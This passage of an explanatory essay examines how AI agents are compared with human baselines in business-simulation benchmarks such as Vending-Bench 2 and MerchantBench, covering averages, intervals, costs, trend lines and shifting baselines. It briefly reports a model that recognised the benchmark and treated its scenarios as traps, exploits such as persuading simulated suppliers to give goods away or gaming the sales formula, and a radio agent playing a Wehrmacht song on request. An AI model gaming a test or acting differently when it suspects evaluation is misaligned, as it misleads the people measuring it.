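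The choice of scale also affects how quickly agents seem to be catching up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the minimal loop, the weakest of the 16 configurations, had 3% of the human assets and 18% of the human doublings. Moving from DeepSeek to Qwen closes 24 percentage points of the gap in assets and leaves 73, while it closes 51 points of the gap in doublings and leaves 30.

The agent beat people on margin, profit per order and profit per action, but people earned nearly four times as much. These measures are easy to misuse because a shop that sells a few very profitable items will do well on all three.

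### Which runs and which average

Suppose the agent runs the stationery shop five times and ends with $1,000, $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $12,000. The newcomer's $6,000 is the baseline.

| Statistic | Agent's result | Compared with the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $5,000 | 83% |
| Median (the middle run) | $4,000 | 67% |
| Geometric mean | $3,570 | 59% |
| Best run | $12,000 | 200% |
| Worst run | $1,000 | 17% |
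| Runs that match or beat the newcomer | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The mean suits someone who runs many shops, because good and bad years average out. The worst run is more useful to someone with one shop and no savings. The best run, which CEO-Bench uses for its ranking, tends to rise with the number of attempts, so it shouldn't be compared with a person's only attempt.

One poor run sharply lowers the geometric mean, and a run that ends at zero makes it zero. An agent that made exactly $4,000 every time could therefore rank below an agent with more variable results on the arithmetic mean and above it on the geometric mean. Andon Labs' leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2 lets visitors switch between the two.

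The same choice affects MerchantBench. The standard deviation of Qwen3.7-Max's three Hermes runs was 55% of their mean, so the best run must have ended between RMB 78,000 and 106,000 (36% to 49% of the human mean) and the worst between RMB 13,000 and 41,000 (6% to 19%). GPT-5.6 Sol with the minimal loop averaged only RMB 40,890, but its runs varied so little that all three must have ended near RMB 39,000 or higher, which would make it safer for someone with one attempt.

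Qwen's 27% is also the highest of 16 averages, and picking the highest favours lucky results. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average across the two scaffolds, RMB 46,910, and using that instead would make the headline figure 22%.

Ratios work for profit because profit has a natural zero. The quality of a legal memo has none, so researchers use win rates or pass rates instead. A win rate ignores the size of each win or loss, so an agent whose work is slightly better on six tasks and dangerously wrong on four still wins 60%. A pass rate depends on where the designers set the pass mark, and it can't be compared with human performance unless people took the same test. Its growth can also look fast or slow depending on whether successes or failures are counted. In the Remote Labor Index, the rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, which is 16.5 times as many successes but only 40% fewer failures.

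Every gap should be reported with an interval. In September 2026, Andon Labs' leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± $1,181. The $245 difference is well inside either margin, so their order could be due to chance, whereas GPT-6 Astra is clearly ahead of both at $15,515 ± $1,074. These margins cover only the agents' scores, and the human figure is much more uncertain. Astra's score is 25% of the $63,000 estimate of good human play, but 69% of the most cautious recalculation of that estimate, which is about $22,400 including the starting money.

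### Costs, scaffolds and circumstances

Earnings comparisons leave out the cost of running the agent. Andon Labs points out that GPT-6 Sol gets 93% of GPT-6 Astra's score in Vending-Bench 2 for an eighth of the price. Subtracting model fees from the balances cuts Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. The calculation is rough because Andon Labs' fees ignore the discounts providers give for repeated input, and the simulation already charges agents a flat rate for the text they write, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

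Andon Labs also plots score against cost and draws a line through the models that no other model beats on both. The same chart could include a person. A simulated year might take a person 50 to 100 hours, which at $25 an hour would cost $1,250 to $2,500, more than Astra's $810.

Token fees can decide whether a real shop survives. Petersson showed in a mid-2026 talk that Andon Market had taken $17,194 from 512 sales and spent $15,744 on tokens, which left $1,450 for goods, rent and staff.

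A gap can also narrow when the scaffold changes. In MerchantBench, Qwen3.7-Max reached 9% of the human mean with the minimal loop and 27% with Hermes. A reader who saw 9% one year and 27% the next would conclude that models had improved, although the model was the same.

In real businesses, circumstances change along with the model. Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 at its Stockholm café after Gemini lost about $6,000, not counting fixed costs. Results improved modestly, but Petersson warns against reading much into this because newspaper coverage was drawing unusual numbers of customers while Gemini ran the café.

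### Straight lines and crossing dates

Andon Labs fits a straight line through the Vending-Bench 2 scores of models that were the best so far when they came out. It does this separately for Western and Chinese models and projects when the Chinese line will cross the Western one. The projected date has moved back twice.

| When | Western models, gain per month | Chinese models, gain per month | Chinese lag | Projected crossing |
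|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | $693 | $1,004 | 141 days | February 2027 |
| Mid-2026 | $799 | $1,047 | 131 days | August 2027 |
| September 2026 | $822 | $1,047 | 111 days | October 2027 |

The mid-2026 figures come from Petersson's slides, and the September figures come from Andon Labs' page. The spring figures come from *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an AI-written summary of an earlier version of that page.

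The lag shrank each time, yet the crossing moved further away. The time left until two straight lines cross is roughly

months = (L × W) / (C − W)

where L is the lag in months, W is the Western gain per month and C is the Chinese gain per month. The top of the fraction is the present gap in dollars, and the bottom is how much of it closes each month. In September, the gap was 3.65 × $822 ≈ $3,000 and was closing at $225 a month, which gives about 13 months. In spring, the gap was about $3,200 but was closing at $311 a month, which gives about 10.

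The date is so unstable because it depends on a small difference between two large slopes. With the same lag, the crossing would have been 27 months away if the Western gain in September had been $100 a month higher, and eight months away if it had been $100 lower. One new record can change a slope by $100 a month.

A line through records also can't fall, so it hides models that do worse than their predecessors. Petersson says that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored so far below Opus 4.7 that Andon Labs first suspected a fault in the benchmark. He later linked Opus 4.8's drop to Anthropic's removal of a part of its training meant to develop business skills. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that by mid-November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484 and Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth with $9,628. Fable 5.2 recalled the benchmark's paper,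 suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. A line through Anthropic's records alone would be nearly flat after Opus 4.7, while the best Grok score has risen by about $930 a month.

The choice of models matters just as much on broader measures. Epoch AI finds that record scores on its Capabilities Index have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but by only 6 points a year among models without reasoning training.

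Researchers can report how far one group of models trails another in time without forecasting anything. On the same index, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that measuring a lag requires choosing which release to count from, because models come out at intervals and rarely score the same. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored $8,314 in Vending-Bench 2, between Opus 4.6 ($8,018) and Opus 4.7 ($10,937), so counting from the release of Opus 4.6 overstates the lag and counting from Opus 4.7 understates it. scaling01 prefers to compare fitted lines, though this makes the lag depend on the fit.

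### The shape of the curve and the date of parity

The projected date for agents to match people depends on the shape of the curve as well as its slope. A straight line adds the same amount to the score every month, while an exponential multiplies the score by the same factor and so looks straight on a logarithmic scale. METR uses an exponential for time horizons. An S-shaped curve starts out like an exponential, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling.

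Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored $5,478 in Vending-Bench 2, about a third of Gemini 4 Carbon's leading score a year later. The table extends four curves through these two scores to the cautious and the original estimates of good human play.

| Curve | Reaches $22,400 | Reaches $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | May 2027 | early 2031 |
| Exponential | February 2027 | early 2028 |
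| S-shaped, ceiling of $70,000 | March 2027 | mid-2029 |
| S-shaped, ceiling of $30,000 | May 2027 | never |

All four curves pass through both scores. Their projected dates for reaching the nearer target fall within about three months of each other, but their dates for the distant target differ by years. If the baseline is the roughly $2,400 that a beginner would earn by keeping up the first Vending-Bench player's daily gain, agents had already passed it in November 2025. Depending on the curve and baseline chosen, the estimated date of parity on this benchmark therefore ranges from 2025 to never.

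A straight line can fit past scores well even if the growth isn't linear. Andon Labs' Western line has an R² of 0.95, meaning it accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. But a score that grows by exactly 50% at each of four steps (1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375, 5.06) also fits a straight line with an R² of 0.95. Records can only rise, so almost any series of them will look fairly straight over a short period.

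Knowledge of the task is more useful than the fitted curve for predicting future scores. A vending machine has limited slots and customers, which suggests that scores will eventually flatten. But *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes ways around those limits, including selling tungsten cubes at $500 each, persuading simulated suppliers to give goods away and exploiting the sales formula. An agent that used them could score far above $63,000 without getting better at running a vending business.

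### When agents pass the baseline

After agents pass a human baseline, researchers can make the task harder, compare the agents with stronger people, or retire the benchmark. Andon Labs made the second version of Vending-Bench harder, compared agents' scores on it with the $63,000 estimate instead of the one person's $844, and now lists the original on its website as deprecated.

In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.6 times the person's net worth. In the benchmark's second version, Gemini 3 Pro earned 9% of the estimate. Because the baseline changed, someone who followed only the human comparison would think that agents had become much worse at running a vending machine.

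There is a good case for a higher standard. One beginner set the original baseline in five hours, so passing it was weak evidence that agents could run a business. An employer would want to know how agents compare with someone competent. Andon Labs also based the new difficulties on its experience with real machines, which makes the simulation more realistic.

If designers set a new standard after every success, critics can fairly accuse them of moving the goalposts, because agents would always be "far below human level" whatever they achieved. The criticism is partly fair here, because Andon Labs replaced a measured standard with a calculated one that nobody has tested. Models also still had room to improve on the original benchmark. The Decoder reports that Backlund and Petersson defined saturation as the point where models consistently understand and use the simulation's rules, and did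 not think that models had reached it.

Designers could answer the charge by keeping the old result on record and running some of the same agents on both versions. They could also set several baselines in advance. In the stationery shop, these might be the fixed program's $4,000, the newcomer's $6,000 and the experienced shopkeeper's estimated $11,000. An agent with $5,000 has beaten the program but not the newcomer. When it beats the newcomer, the next baseline is already set, so nobody can say the designers invented it to keep agents behind. A test with an experienced shopkeeper would then replace the estimate.

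Andon Labs is also trying harder tests based on real events. After a radio station run by Gemini played a Wehrmacht marching song at a listener's request, the lab replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in none. Petersson hopes such replays will combine the realism of a live business with the repeatability of a simulation. For the lab's Make Me a Million-Bench, which uses real businesses, the obvious baseline is breaking even. Designers can't change that standard, but it doesn't show how well a human founder would do with the same money.

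### What a claim of human-level performance should state

EcoGym's claim of "super-human performance" leaves unclear which humans the models beat. A useful claim includes the facts in this table, which uses MerchantBench as an example.

| Fact | MerchantBench |
|---|---|
| Who the people were | Three people who had never run an online shop |
| How researchers got the human figure | Measured, from one full simulated year per person |
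| Conditions for people | A dashboard, over five calendar days; hours and pay not reported |
| Which agent | Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, the best of 16 configurations |
| What the score measures | Final net assets, including money still owed to the shop |
| Which statistic | Mean of three runs for the agent, mean of three people |
| Size of the gap | RMB 59,460 against RMB 217,610, or 27% |
| Variation | Standard deviation between the agent's runs of 55% of the mean |
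| Date | July 2026 |

The claim should also include the cost of each run, any human help the agent received, whether the people in the baseline could use AI, and whether that baseline is an estimate.

A claim of "human-level" performance should also name the human standard used, because people's performance varies so much. Hong compares models with what Epoch AI expects of its own employees, so readers know which standard the models failed to meet. A result can meet most of these requirements in one sentence: in July 2026, the best of 16 agent configurations averaged about a quarter of the profit that three first-time sellers made in one simulated year each.
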